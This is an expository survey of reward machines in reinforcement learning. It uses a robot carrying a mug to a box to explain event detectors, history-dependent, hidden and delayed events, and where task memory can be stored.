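# Task events that cannot be read from the current observation in reinforcement learning

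## Reward machines, task events and detectors

A reward machine is a small finite automaton that computes a reinforcement learning agent's reward from named events in the task, such as "mug dropped" or "lid shut". *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea, and researchers have since applied it to grid worlds, simulated robot arms and Minecraft-like games. The automaton relies on a separate detector to identify which events hold at each step. Most work on reward machines has assumed that the detector never makes mistakes. That assumption is hardest to meet for events that cannot be read from the agent's current observation because they depend on the past, on something out of view or on what has yet to happen.

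### Agents, states and observations

At each step the world is in some state *s*, a description of everything that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′*, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write as a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩. S is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after action a in state s, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over the episode.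 "Markov" means that the probability of s′ depends only on s and a, and the reward depends only on s, a and s′, regardless of what happened earlier.

Robots rarely have access to the whole state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives an observation o instead of the state s, and ω(o | s) is the probability of observing o in state s. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) explains that transitions and rewards that are Markovian over states need not be Markovian over observations. The best action may then depend on the observation history (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. An agent that knew p and ω could compress this history into a probability for every world state without losing useful information, but a reinforcement learning agent usually starts out knowing neither.

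### A mug, a box and a camera

One example is a robot that must carry a mug to a box without dropping it, put the mug in and shut the lid. An overhead camera shows the table, the lid and, only while the lid is up, the inside of the box. A sensor in the gripper detects whether the gripper is holding something. A fall may crack the mug, and the crack shows only when someone later fills the mug. The state consists of the positions of the mug, gripper and lid, and whether the mug is cracked. The observation consists of the camera image and the gripper sensor's reading.

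The robot should receive a reward of 1 for finishing the job without a drop and 0 otherwise. No function r(s, a, s′) can give this reward. Suppose that in one episode the robot carries the mug straight to the box, and in another it drops the mug without cracking it, then picks it up and continues. Both episodes end with the same transition, closing the lid over an intact mug. The function must return the same number for that transition each time, but the correct reward is 1 in the first episode and 0 in the second.

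Researchers in automated planning worked on this problem before reward machines existed. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) give the example of a care robot that is rewarded if a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. The traditional remedy is to add just enough of the past to the state to make the reward Markovian again, and Thiébaux and colleagues credit the formal version to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in 1996. If the reward is given only the first time a goal holds, one extra bit recording whether the goal has already held is enough. Designing the enlarged state by hand can be very difficult for longer tasks, so this line of work generated it automatically from a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. A reward machine is an automaton that supplies the same extra information.

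### How a reward machine works

An event, which most papers call a proposition, is a named statement about the task that is true or false at each step. The mug task needs three:

- "mug dropped": the mug fell from the gripper during this step;
- "mug in box": the mug is inside the box;
- "lid shut": the lid is down.

The label for a step is the set of events the detector reports at that step. Three events allow eight labels, from the empty set to the set of all three.

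Toro Icarte and colleagues define two forms of reward machine in their 2020 paper. The simpler form is a tuple ⟨U, u0, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, u0 is the state in which every episode starts, and F is a set of terminal states that end the episode. The transition function δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next machine state from the current state u and the label σ, and the reward function δᵣ(u, σ) gives the reward for that step as a number. The more general form outputs a reward function over (s, a, s′) at each step, and the simpler form is a special case of it.

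In the mug task, state u0 means the robot has not dropped the mug and has not finished the job, u1 means it has dropped the mug, and u2 means it has finished the job without dropping the mug. Only u2 is terminal.

| Machine state | Label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | contains "mug dropped" | u1 | 0 |
| u0 | contains "mug in box" and "lid shut" but not "mug dropped" | u2 | 1 |
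| u0 | any other label | u0 | 0 |
| u1 | any label | u1 | 0 |

The office grid world in the 2020 paper contains a similar task. The agent earns 1 for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations along the way. Breaking a decoration ends the episode immediately. In the mug machine, the episode continues after a drop, so the machine state has to record the drop while the robot does other things.

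A trace is a sequence of labels. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) begin each trace with a label for the starting state. In the mug task that label is empty and leaves the machine in u0, so the following run starts with the first action.

| Step | What the robot does | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
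| 1 | grasps the mug | { } | u0 | 0 |
| 2 | carries it towards the box | { } | u0 | 0 |
| 3 | holds it over the open box | { } | u0 | 0 |
| 4 | lowers it in and lets go | {mug in box} | u0 | 0 |
| 5 | shuts the lid | {mug in box, lid shut} | u2 | 1 |

The return is γ⁴, or about 0.96 if γ is 0.99. If the mug instead slips at step 2, the label for that step becomes {mug dropped}. The robot picks the mug up again at step 3, and the labels at steps 4 and 5 are the same as before, but the machine stays in u1 from step 2 onward and gives no reward.

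The machine state is therefore the missing piece of the past. Toro Icarte and colleagues make this exact by building a new Markov decision process whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of a world state and a machine state. Write L(s, a, s′) for the label that the detector returns for a move. While the machine is not in a terminal state, the new transition probabilities and rewards are

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise;

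r′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on a step before the current one. The world state and the action determine the probabilities of s′, the move determines the label, and the label and u determine the next machine state and the reward. Every policy has the same expected return in this enlarged process as in the original task with the machine attached, so ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning apply to it. The enlarged process has more states, however. The mug machine has three states, so there are up to three times as many pairs ⟨s, u⟩ as world states. The construction also assumes that the agent observes s. If the agent observes only o, these properties are not guaranteed for the pair ⟨o, u⟩.

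Reward machines cannot express every reward. A machine with one state can express any Markovian reward, and machines with more states can also express rewards that depend on the history only through a finite set of regular expressions, which are the patterns a finite automaton can recognise. No reward machine can count without an upper limit. For example, a machine could penalise the robot for each drop as it happens, or use one state per drop to reduce the final reward for up to three drops, but it could not make the final reward depend on the exact number of drops if that number had no limit.

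Reward machines can also reward partial progress. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. The machine gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. If the agent loses the key before the door is open, the machine returns to its first state and subtracts the 0.2, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key.

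### What the detector reads

The reward machine receives all its input from the detector, which most papers call a labelling function. Across papers, the detector outputs a label or a single event, but its inputs differ considerably, and what it can report depends on them.

In the 2018 work, the input was only the resulting state, so the update rule in the supplement by Toro Icarte and colleagues uses L(s′). By 2020 the same group had moved to the triple (s, a, s′), which Parac and colleagues also use. The change matters in the mug example if each step lasts long enough for a falling mug to land. If the mug is on the table in the resulting state, a detector given only that state cannot tell whether the robot set it down or dropped it. With the triple, the detector can identify a drop because the gripper held the mug in s, the action was "carry" and the mug lies on the table in s′.

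Other papers use narrower inputs. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) uses a detector that returns exactly one event per state, so the finished mug task would need a combined event, "mug in shut box". *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) labels state-action pairs. A slip is a chance outcome of carrying, and the state-action pair is the same whether or not the mug slips, so its label cannot record the slip. The paper's "observation" states are world states in the terms used above, because the transitions are Markovian over them.

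In a second group of papers, the detector takes observations as input. Toro Icarte and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, define it on (o, a, o′), the observation before an action, the action and the observation after it. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) uses only the current observation, in grid worlds where the agent observes a 5×5 region in front of it. Some of its events are defined by what the agent can see. For example, an object counts as next to another only if this happens within the agent's visual field. An event defined this way can never occur out of view, but it is not the same as the event without that condition. "Mug visibly in box" becomes false when the lid shuts, although the mug has not moved.

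*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) defines an ideal detector on states in its background section, but its method replaces this with a detector on images, a vision-language model (a model that takes in pictures and text) whose labels may be wrong. It does this because detectors often need the internal state of the environment, which a robot working from camera images may not have. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) departs furthest from detecting events in a single observation. It keeps a true detector on (s, a, s′) to define the reward, and gives the agent an "abstraction model", which takes the whole observation history as input and may make mistakes.

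A detector gets the most information when its input is the simulator itself. Creus Castanver and colleagues define their detector as a function of a state and an action, but implement it as a set of short Python functions, written by a language model, whose only argument is the simulator object. One function checks what the agent is carrying. Another searches every cell of the grid for an open door, regardless of where the agent is. Such a function could look up the coordinates of the mug under the closed lid, but it would be useless on a physical robot with an overhead camera.

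For the mug task the inputs compare as follows.

| Input to the detector | Can it report "mug dropped"? | Can it report "mug in box" under a shut lid? | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| resulting state s′ | no | yes | Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2018 |
| s, a, s′ | yes | yes | Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2020; Parac and colleagues |
| current observation | no | no | Furelos-Blanco and colleagues; Parac and Ardon |
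| o, a, o′ | yes, from the gripper reading | only at the step when the lid closes | Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2021 |
| observation history | yes | yes, if nothing can move the mug unseen | Li and colleagues (abstraction model) |
| simulator object | only if the simulator keeps a record | yes | Creus Castanver and colleagues |

The entry for (o, a, o′) depends on the time step. At step 5, the earlier image shows the mug in the open box and the later one shows the lid closed, so together they show that the mug is in the closed box. At step 6, both images show a closed lid, so they don't show whether the mug is inside.

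These differences change the reward the machine gives. If the detector reads only the current observation in the same five steps, the label at step 5 is {lid shut}, the machine stays in u0, and the robot gets no reward for a finished job. The drop is a worse case, because the label after a fall is empty, just as it is after the robot sets the mug down. A clean episode and a spoiled one can then produce the same trace, and no machine that reads those labels, however large, can reward them differently. Such a detector therefore breaks Parac and colleagues' requirement that labels preserve enough of the history for the trace to determine the reward and the end of the episode.

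The detector that determines the reward may also use inputs that the agent doesn't have. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot waiter that must serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. An outside authority has sensors for the guests' identities and ages and for what each has received. The robot has none of these sensors, but it receives the rewards and the current automaton state. The paper offers a proof that the robot can learn an optimal policy from its own features and that state. However, one step of the proof drops the authority's current features from the transition probabilities, which is valid only if they don't help predict its next features. In this example they do help, because a guest who is a minor now will still be a minor one step later.

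Li and colleagues compare an agent that receives the true labels while it acts with one that does not. The best achievable behaviour is the same for both in a fully observable world, but it can differ in a partially observable one because a label may carry information about the state that the observations lack. Suppose an episode of the mug task starts with the lid shut and no mug on the table. A robot with only the camera has to open the lid to find out whether the mug is already inside, but a robot that also receives labels from a detector that reads the state can find out from those.

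## Events that depend on the past, on hidden facts or on the future

The information a detector receives determines an event if, whenever two possible histories give the detector the same information, the event is true in both or false in both. A single pair of histories that give the same information, with the event true in one and false in the other, is enough to show that the detector cannot always report the event correctly.

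### The determination test

Write ω for the complete history of an episode, with every state, action and observation in it, and Ω for the set of histories that can happen. An event has a truth value eₜ(ω) at each step t, and a source returns some part cₜ(ω) of the history. The source determines the event if, for every step t and all ω and ω′ in Ω,

cₜ(ω) = cₜ(ω′) implies eₜ(ω) = eₜ(ω′).

If the condition holds, some function maps each value of the source to the right answer, so a perfect detector with that input exists. If it fails, any detector with that input gives the same answer in two histories with different right answers.

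Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, state this condition for whole tasks. They treat a task as a set T of complete histories and use a function c, a "condenser", that discards part of each history. The task is well-posed under c if c⁻¹(c(T)) = T, meaning that no unsuccessful history looks the same as a successful one after c is applied. In one of their examples, a robot without sensors starts in an unknown cell of a ten-cell corridor and must visit the leftmost cell. Success can be determined from the record of states but not from the record of actions, because a robot that repeatedly steps right and then left has visited the leftmost cell if it started in cell 1 but never will if it started in cell 2.

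A source may also settle an event in some episodes and not in others. It settles the event in a particular history if the event occurs in all or none of the possible histories with the same source value. A source that determines an event settles it in every history.

Five sources matter most for reward machines:

- the current observation, oₜ;
- the observation history, (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ);
- the current state, sₜ;
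- the state history with the actions, (s₀, a₀, …, sₜ);
- the observations up to k steps later, (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ₊ₖ).

The observation history includes the current observation, so it determines every event that the current observation determines, and adding later observations never reduces this set. Likewise, the state history determines every event that the current state determines. But states do not always determine everything that observations do. Sakçak and colleagues describe a sensor that reports the correct distance with a random plus or minus sign. Two runs through the same states can produce different signs, so the states do not determine whether a negative reading has ever appeared.

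### Three classes of event

An event is visible if the current observation determines it. "Observation" means the agent's observation unless the text names another observer. Definitions of the other classes follow.

- A **hidden event** is one that the current state determines and the current observation does not.
- A **history-dependent event** is one that the current state and current observation together do not determine, but the state and observation histories up to now do.
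- A **delayed event** is one that the observation history leaves open at step t in some episodes, and that observations up to a later step then settle.

A delayed event can also be hidden or history-dependent, because the relevant fact may be fixed long before the agent can observe it. Other delayed events depend on facts that are still undetermined at step t.

Some formal languages mark dependence on the past in their grammar. *Representing Rewards with PLTL* describes a logic with the operators "previously" and "since". A formula without these operators describes a set of states, while a formula with them describes a set of finite sequences of states. "Mug ever dropped" becomes "true since mug dropped", where "true" is a condition that always holds. However, the operators are only a hint that an event depends on the past. If every episode starts with the mug on the table, "the mug started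 on the table" is a statement about the past, but it is always true, so any source determines it.

### Seven events worked through

Suppose every episode of the mug task starts with an intact mug on the table, an empty gripper and the lid up. Only the robot moves the mug, and it can pick up nothing else. The mug can fall off the table, out of the camera's view. A person may raise or lower the lid in front of the camera, but never in the same step as the robot, and may fill the mug while it stands on the table. The key and the kitchen in the table below belong to other tasks.

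| Event at step t | Current observation | Observation history | Current state | State history | Observations up to k steps later | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mug held" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | visible |
| "mug ever dropped" | no | yes | no | yes | yes | history-dependent |
| "mug in the shut box" | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | hidden |
| "box was shut by the robot" | no | yes | no | yes | yes | history-dependent |
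| "key lost" | no | yes | no | no | yes | history-dependent |
| "kitchen already clean" | no | no | yes | yes | only if the agent has entered by then | hidden and delayed |
| "mug will leak" | no | no | no | no | yes | delayed |

The gripper sensor shows at every step whether the event "mug held" is true. If the robot could also pick up a cup that looks the same from above, the sensor reading and the image would not be enough to tell the mug from the cup, and the event would be hidden.

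The event "mug ever dropped" depends on the past. A robot that drops the mug without cracking it and picks it up again can reach the same state, with the same observation, as a robot that never dropped it. The observation history distinguishes them because the first robot's gripper reading changes from full to empty during a "carry" action. In some episodes the current state is enough to tell, since a cracked mug must have fallen if only a fall can crack it. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) has a similar image-based task, where the current image shows whether the agent is on an item but not which items it visited earlier.

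The event "the mug is in the shut box" cannot be read from the current image, which shows a closed lid and no mug both when the mug is in the box and when it has fallen on the floor. It can be read from the observation history, because the history includes the last image of the open box and the mug cannot leave while the lid is down. If the mug could never leave the table, its absence from the current image would be enough to show that it was in the box.

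The event **"box was shut by the robot"** is true when the lid is down and the robot was the last to lower it. After the robot has moved its gripper away, the scene looks the same as if a person had shut the lid. The observation history includes the robot's own actions, so it shows whether the robot shut the lid.

**"Key lost"** has two meanings. In the grid world of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, it means that the agent picked up the key and let go of it before opening the door. A key on the floor may look the same whether or not the agent has carried it, so this event follows the pattern of "mug ever dropped". In the table, it means that the robot cannot work out where the key is. If a robot's camera sometimes fails to recognise a key in plain view, two robots can pass the same key along the same path and only one may register it. Their state histories are identical, but the key is lost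 only to the robot that missed it. A robot's observation history determines what it can work out, and so always determines this event.

Sakçak and colleagues prove the same point for a robot that must find out which side of a symmetrical room it is on. Its light sensor may return "indeterminate" in any cell, so the states do not determine whether it has received a useful reading.

Li and colleagues built a simulated home in which a cleaning agent starts in the foyer. Before it leaves, the dishes must be clean, the stove wiped and the trash emptied, but some of these chores may already be done. Until the agent enters the kitchen, its observations are the same whether or not the kitchen is already clean, so an agent that stays in the foyer never finds out. The kitchen changes only if the agent acts, so when the agent first looks inside, it also learns whether the kitchen was clean at every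 earlier step.

**"Mug will leak"** means here that water will start to run out of the mug within the next k steps. This depends on the future, because two histories can be identical up to now and then differ in whether the person fills the cracked mug or leaves it empty. Without the limit of k steps, we may not know whether the event happens until the episode ends. "The mug would leak if someone filled it" is a different event that depends on a hidden fact about the current state, namely whether the mug is cracked.

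### How the set-up changes the class

The test covers only histories that can happen, so an event's class can change when new histories become possible. If only the robot can touch the lid, a closed lid means that the robot closed it, and "box was shut by the robot" is visible. If a person can also open and shut the box, the event is history-dependent.

Suppose the person can also take the mug out through a flap at the back, out of the camera's view. The event "mug in the shut box" is still hidden, and the observation history no longer determines it. Opening the lid later may not help, because an empty box does not show whether the person took the mug out before or after step t. The kitchen is easier because nothing in it changes until the agent acts.

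A designer can also make a past event visible in the current observation. Parac, Ardon and colleagues showed a vision-language model frames in random order from the task "reach a triangle, then reach a circle" and asked it to estimate progress. They then measured the rank correlation between the estimates and the true order of the frames, where 1 is perfect. Over 200 optimal episodes, the correlation was 0.541 in the ordinary grid world and 0.878 in a version that turned visited objects yellow, so that each frame showed which objects had already been reached. The yellow colour was an experimental aid that an agent in the unmodified environment would not have.

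### The objection that everything can be a state fact

Any past event becomes a fact about the current state if the state is large enough to record it. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove accepted this in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) as a way to handle rewards that depend on history. In the mug task, adding one bit that switches on at the first drop would be enough. The current state would then determine "mug ever dropped", and the event would count as hidden instead of history-dependent.

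The objection is correct, so an event's class depends on how the state is defined. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) makes this choice explicit. It defines the state as Φ(h), a summary of the history h, and searches for a good function Φ. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has a task in which the agent sees only its current area and cannot tell whether it has acquired a key. The states in that task include flags that the observation "corridor" does not show, so a past event stored in such a flag is a hidden fact.

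One rule for choosing the state is to include only what affects the world's next state. Under this rule, the state includes the mug's position and its crack, but not a record of a harmless drop, which affects only the reward. The state also includes velocity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of two identical camera images taken while a robot moves at different velocities. The same action then leads to different next states, so a state without velocity is incomplete.

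Adding the bit to the state also gives the agent no new information unless something computes the bit and shows it to the agent. Keeping the whole past instead of one well-chosen bit quickly becomes impractical. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers storing every past state and action in methods that infer an unknown reward from demonstrations, and finds that this makes the state space explode. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are up to 100 × 400⁵, or about 10¹⁵, histories of five steps, whereas adding the drop bit gives at most 200 states.

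### Momentary and lasting events

"Mug dropped" is a momentary event, true only in steps when the mug falls. "Lid shut" is a lasting event that stays true until someone raises the lid. The cookie task of Toro Icarte and colleagues has both kinds. "The agent pushed the button with its last action" is momentary, while "the agent is in the same room as a cookie" can last for many steps.

Logics of action call a property that changes over time a fluent. Uchitel, in *Fluent Temporal Logic for Discrete-Time Event-Based Models*, describes fluents as the link between models built from events and properties stated over states. Imperial College London's *A.5 FLTL* writes a fluent as two sets of actions, those that make it true and those that make it false, together with its initial value. For the mug task this gives

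- mug held = ⟨{grasp}, {let go, drop}⟩, initially false;
- mug ever dropped = ⟨{drop}, { }⟩, initially false.

The second set for "mug ever dropped" is empty, so nothing can make the event false again.

Formalisms differ on when an event changes a fluent. In Imperial College London's version, the fluent becomes true immediately. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) uses a version of the event calculus, another logic of events and their effects. There, a fluent holds at time T if an event initiated it at an earlier time and nothing has terminated it since. If the mug falls at step 2, "mug ever dropped" is true from step 2 in the first system and from step 3 in the second. Under the second rule, a task that ends when the mug falls would never register the drop.

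Momentary and lasting events also need different amounts of memory. "Mug dropped" is history-dependent under the definitions above, but the observations just before and after the fall, with the action between them, determine it. "Mug ever dropped" may need a record from any earlier step. A detector that misses a lasting event at one step may catch it at the next, but it has only one chance to detect a fall. However, lasting events can cause a reward machine to give the same reward repeatedly. A machine that gives a reward of 0.2 whenever the label contains "mug in box" does so at every step the mug stays there. To give the reward only once, it has to change state after the first reward or use the momentary event "mug put in box".

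### Events that cannot be determined and events read with error

A detector can be wrong because its input lacks the necessary information or because it misinterprets that information. Li and colleagues give an example of missing information in one of their proofs. The world is in one of two equally likely states for the whole episode, and the agent receives the same observation in both. After any number of steps, the probability that the world is in the first state is still 0.5, so no detector that uses only the observations can do better than guessing.

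A more accurate detector can help when the current observation shows an event but the detector misreads it. Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm on a task that requires closing and locking a drawer and a window. The success rate was 0.53 with labels from a vision-language model and 0.97 with the true labels. The images show the drawer and the window, but the model was least reliable at recognising that they were closed, so better detection could recover much of the difference.

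Training a detector on more data does not supply information that its input lacks. Li and colleagues kept training their detectors on new data from the agent in the kitchen task and in a driving task, to check that partial observability stayed difficult with virtually unlimited data. The car in the driving task has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the traffic light's colour when it reverses into the intersection. An error rate alone does not show whether a detector lacks information or needs more training, but two histories with the same input and different correct answers show that information is missing.

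Noise in a sensor does not always destroy information. The distance sensor with the random sign still determines the robot's position, because the robot can ignore the sign. Other noise leaves every answer possible but makes some much more likely. Gürtler and Kaminski (2025), in *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments*, describe a patient who has a disease with probability 0.9, receives a medicine that cures it with probability 0.25, and then takes a test that is right 95% of the time. After the medicine the probability of disease is 0.675. A negative test lowers it to

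0.675 × 0.05 / (0.675 × 0.05 + 0.325 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10.

Any sequence of test results is possible for both a sick and a healthy patient, so the results never determine the disease with certainty, but they still support a good estimate. In Gürtler and Kaminski's framework, a statement about observable variables always has probability 0 or 1, and a statement about unobservable ones can have any probability in between. These probabilities distinguish an event that is nearly certain from one that is as likely as not, although the observations strictly determine neither.

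### Whose observations count

The agent, the reward machine and a human evaluator often receive different information, so an event can be visible to one and hidden from another. The reward machine receives only labels. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an example in which an agent must bring coffee to an office but has an ambiguous estimate of which squares contain the coffee and the office. The true labels would determine the true reward, but no reward machine can reproduce that reward from labels based on the agent's estimate.

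In the mug task, an evaluator who sees only the final image cannot tell whether the robot dropped the mug. An evaluator who watches the whole video might see the fall but has no gripper readings, and one who fills the mug afterwards can find a crack that the robot never saw. The agent's own information can also change between training and use. In the driving task, a delayed penalty for running a red light can reveal what happened at the intersection. Li and colleagues assume that the true rewards are available only during training, so the agent would not receive this information in use.

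Confusing these observers can make a policy look good when it is impossible to carry out. In an example from Gürtler and Kaminski, Anna tosses a fair coin out of Bob's sight, and Bob has to guess the result. A program that chooses Bob's guess by reading the coin wins every time, although no strategy available to Bob wins more than half the time. Gürtler and Kaminski's programming language therefore forbids ordinary if-statements on hidden variables. A robot policy has the same flaw if it uses a machine state that depends on hidden events read from the simulator.

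## Keeping the past in the automaton or in the event detector

A designer can use one bit to record whether the robot has ever dropped the mug, and can store that bit in either the reward machine or the event detector. Both choices give the same reward for every episode. However, the agent usually observes the machine state but not the detector's memory, so it has less information while it acts if the bit is stored in the detector.

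### Two encodings of "never dropped"

In the first encoding, which the three-state mug machine uses, the detector has no memory of earlier steps. It reports the momentary event "mug dropped" when the mug falls, and the machine moves from u0 to the failure state u1 and stays there.

In the second encoding, the detector keeps a private bit b, which is 0 at the start of each episode. It sets b to 1 when the mug falls and leaves it at 1 for the rest of the episode, and it reports "mug ever dropped" whenever b is 1. The machine now needs only two states. It stays in v0 with a reward of 0 until a label contains "mug in box" and "lid shut" but not "mug ever dropped". It then moves to the terminal state v1 and gives a reward of 1.

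The table shows both encodings over a run in which the mug slips at step 2. The raw label is the output of a detector without memory.

| Step | Raw label | First machine | Bit b | Label with the private bit | Second machine | Reward in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { } | u0 | 0 | { } | v0 | 0 |
| 2 | {mug dropped} | u1 | 1 | {mug ever dropped} | v0 | 0 |
| 3 | { } | u1 | 1 | {mug ever dropped} | v0 | 0 |
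| 4 | {mug in box} | u1 | 1 | {mug ever dropped, mug in box} | v0 | 0 |
| 5 | {mug in box, lid shut} | u1 | 1 | {mug ever dropped, mug in box, lid shut} | v0 | 0 |

The second machine never leaves v0 in this run. It would also be in v0 at steps 1 to 4 of a run without a drop, so its state does not show whether the robot can still earn the reward.

### Why both encodings express the same tasks

A detector with finite memory turns a sequence of raw labels into a sequence of reported labels, which the reward machine turns into rewards. Combining the two gives a single, larger automaton that turns raw labels directly into rewards.

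To make this exact, let the detector have a finite set B of memory values and a starting value b0. When it reads the raw label σ with memory b, its memory becomes β(b, σ) and it reports λ(b, σ). The reward machine has states U, start u0, transitions δᵤ and rewards δᵣ, as before. The larger machine has the pairs ⟨b, u⟩ as its states and starts in ⟨b0, u0⟩. A pair is terminal when u is, and the machine follows the rules

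Δᵤ(⟨b, u⟩, σ) = ⟨β(b, σ), δᵤ(u, λ(b, σ))⟩;

Δᵣ(⟨b, u⟩, σ) = δᵣ(u, λ(b, σ)).

The proof is by induction on the length of the raw trace. Before the first label, the detector's memory is b0 and the original machine is in u0, which matches the start of the larger machine. Suppose the detector and original machine still match the larger machine after n labels, with memory b and machine state u. On the next raw label σ, the detector outputs λ(b, σ) and updates its memory to β(b, σ). The original machine moves to δᵤ(u, λ(b, σ)) and gives the reward δᵣ(u, λ(b, σ)). The larger machine makes the same updates and gives the same reward by definition, so the two setups still match after n + 1 labels. They therefore give the same rewards throughout and end the episode at the same step.

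The converse is immediate, because a detector without memory is a detector whose set B has one element. The two encodings can therefore express the same tasks. The mug task has four pairs, but ⟨1, v1⟩ never occurs because the machine cannot reach v1 after a drop. The other three, ⟨0, v0⟩, ⟨1, v0⟩ and ⟨0, v1⟩, behave exactly like u0, u1 and u2.

A designer can even move all the memory into the detector. The detector then runs an internal copy of the reward machine and reports events such as "reward of 1 due" and "episode over", so the visible machine needs only one non-terminal state.

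The proof requires B to be finite. Detectors are often ordinary programs, which can keep an integer that grows without limit. Such a detector could count drops and repairs and report "as many repairs as drops", which no reward machine can work out from the raw events. If a machine has n states, then at least two of the n + 1 traces with 0, 1, …, n drops must leave it in the same state. From then on, it responds identically to any number of repairs, although the two traces need different numbers. Thiébaux and colleagues give a similar example, a reward for taking equal numbers of steps to the left and to the right. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) belongs to a line of work that extends the automaton beyond finite memory, in this case with a stack.

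### What the policy can see

The standard construction pairs each world state with a machine state and assumes that the move (s, a, s′) determines the label. With a private bit b, the label also depends on that bit. Closing the lid over an intact mug from ⟨s, v0⟩ gives a reward of 1 if b is 0 and 0 if b is 1, so the world state and machine state no longer determine the reward.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that a policy based on the current world state and the state of an automaton that monitors the task can be optimal for a history-dependent reward. The proof relies on transitions and rewards being Markovian over these pairs. They are Markovian over ⟨s, u⟩ in the first encoding and over the triple ⟨s, b, v⟩ in the second, but not over ⟨s, v⟩.

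The missing bit can make a standard algorithm learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose the robot can carry the mug to the box in one fast step, with a 0.3 chance of dropping it, or in three slow steps without risk. If the mug falls, it does not crack, and the robot needs one step to pick it up and return to where it started. Let γ be 0.9 and W be the estimated value of arriving at the box.

In the first encoding, a drop leads to u1, from which the robot can earn no reward. The fast carry is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × W = 0.63W and the slow carry is worth 0.9³ × W ≈ 0.73W, so the robot learns to carry the mug slowly.

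In the second encoding, a robot that has dropped the mug and picked it up is back at the same pair ⟨s, v0⟩. Q-learning estimates the value of an action from the immediate reward and the estimated value of the next pair. Its estimate Q for the fast carry therefore settles where

Q = 0.9 × (0.7W + 0.3 × 0.9 × Q),

which gives Q ≈ 0.83W. The slow carry is still worth 0.73W, so the robot learns to rush. W itself is lower than before because some robots arrive at the box after a drop and earn nothing, but this lowers both estimates in the same proportion.

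In other tasks, even the best policy that cannot see b loses reward. Suppose the machine also gives 0.4 for putting a previously dropped mug in a reject tray, and a fifth of the mugs have been dropped by the time the robot must choose. Ignoring discounting, a robot that sees b can earn 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 on average, while one that sees only ⟨s, v0⟩ must treat all the mugs alike and can earn at most 0.8.

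One way to restore the missing information is for the machine to move to a failure state the first time a label contains "mug ever dropped". This copies the private bit into the machine state and makes the original bit redundant. The designer can also show b to the policy directly, or give the policy its own memory. Parac and Ardon used recurrent policies, which carry information from step to step, for comparison methods that had no machine state. They did so in two domains where the images do not show which subgoals the agent has completed. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) warn in *Live LTL Progress Tracking* that such learned memories become slower and less accurate as they grow, partly because the network cannot reliably identify which past events matter. *DeepDFA* (2026) instead supplies the missing history in an image-based game by tracking the machine state.

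Creus Castanver and colleagues trained one agent on up to ten grid-world tasks at once. When the agent received the reward machine's rewards but no description of the current machine state, it learned several tasks but struggled as their number grew. When it also received the description, it maintained high performance on all ten. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because a description such as "pick up a blue key" also helps the agent tell which task it is doing.

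### Rewards written in past-tense logic

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove had a formal language for such rewards in 1996. As Thiébaux and colleagues explain, a reward function in this language is a list of pairs (f : r), where f is a formula about the sequence of states so far and r is a number. At each step the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true. Writing ⊖f for "f was true one step ago" and ◇f for "f is true now or was true at some earlier step", the language can distinguish several kinds of reward:

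- (lid shut : 1) gives 1 at every step when the lid is down;
- (lid shut ∧ ¬⊖◇ lid shut : 1) gives 1 only the first time the lid is down;
- (mug in box ∧ lid shut ∧ ¬◇ mug dropped : 1) gives 1 when the job is finished and the mug has never fallen.

In the last formula, "mug dropped" is part of the state, so each state must record whether the mug fell in the step that led to it.

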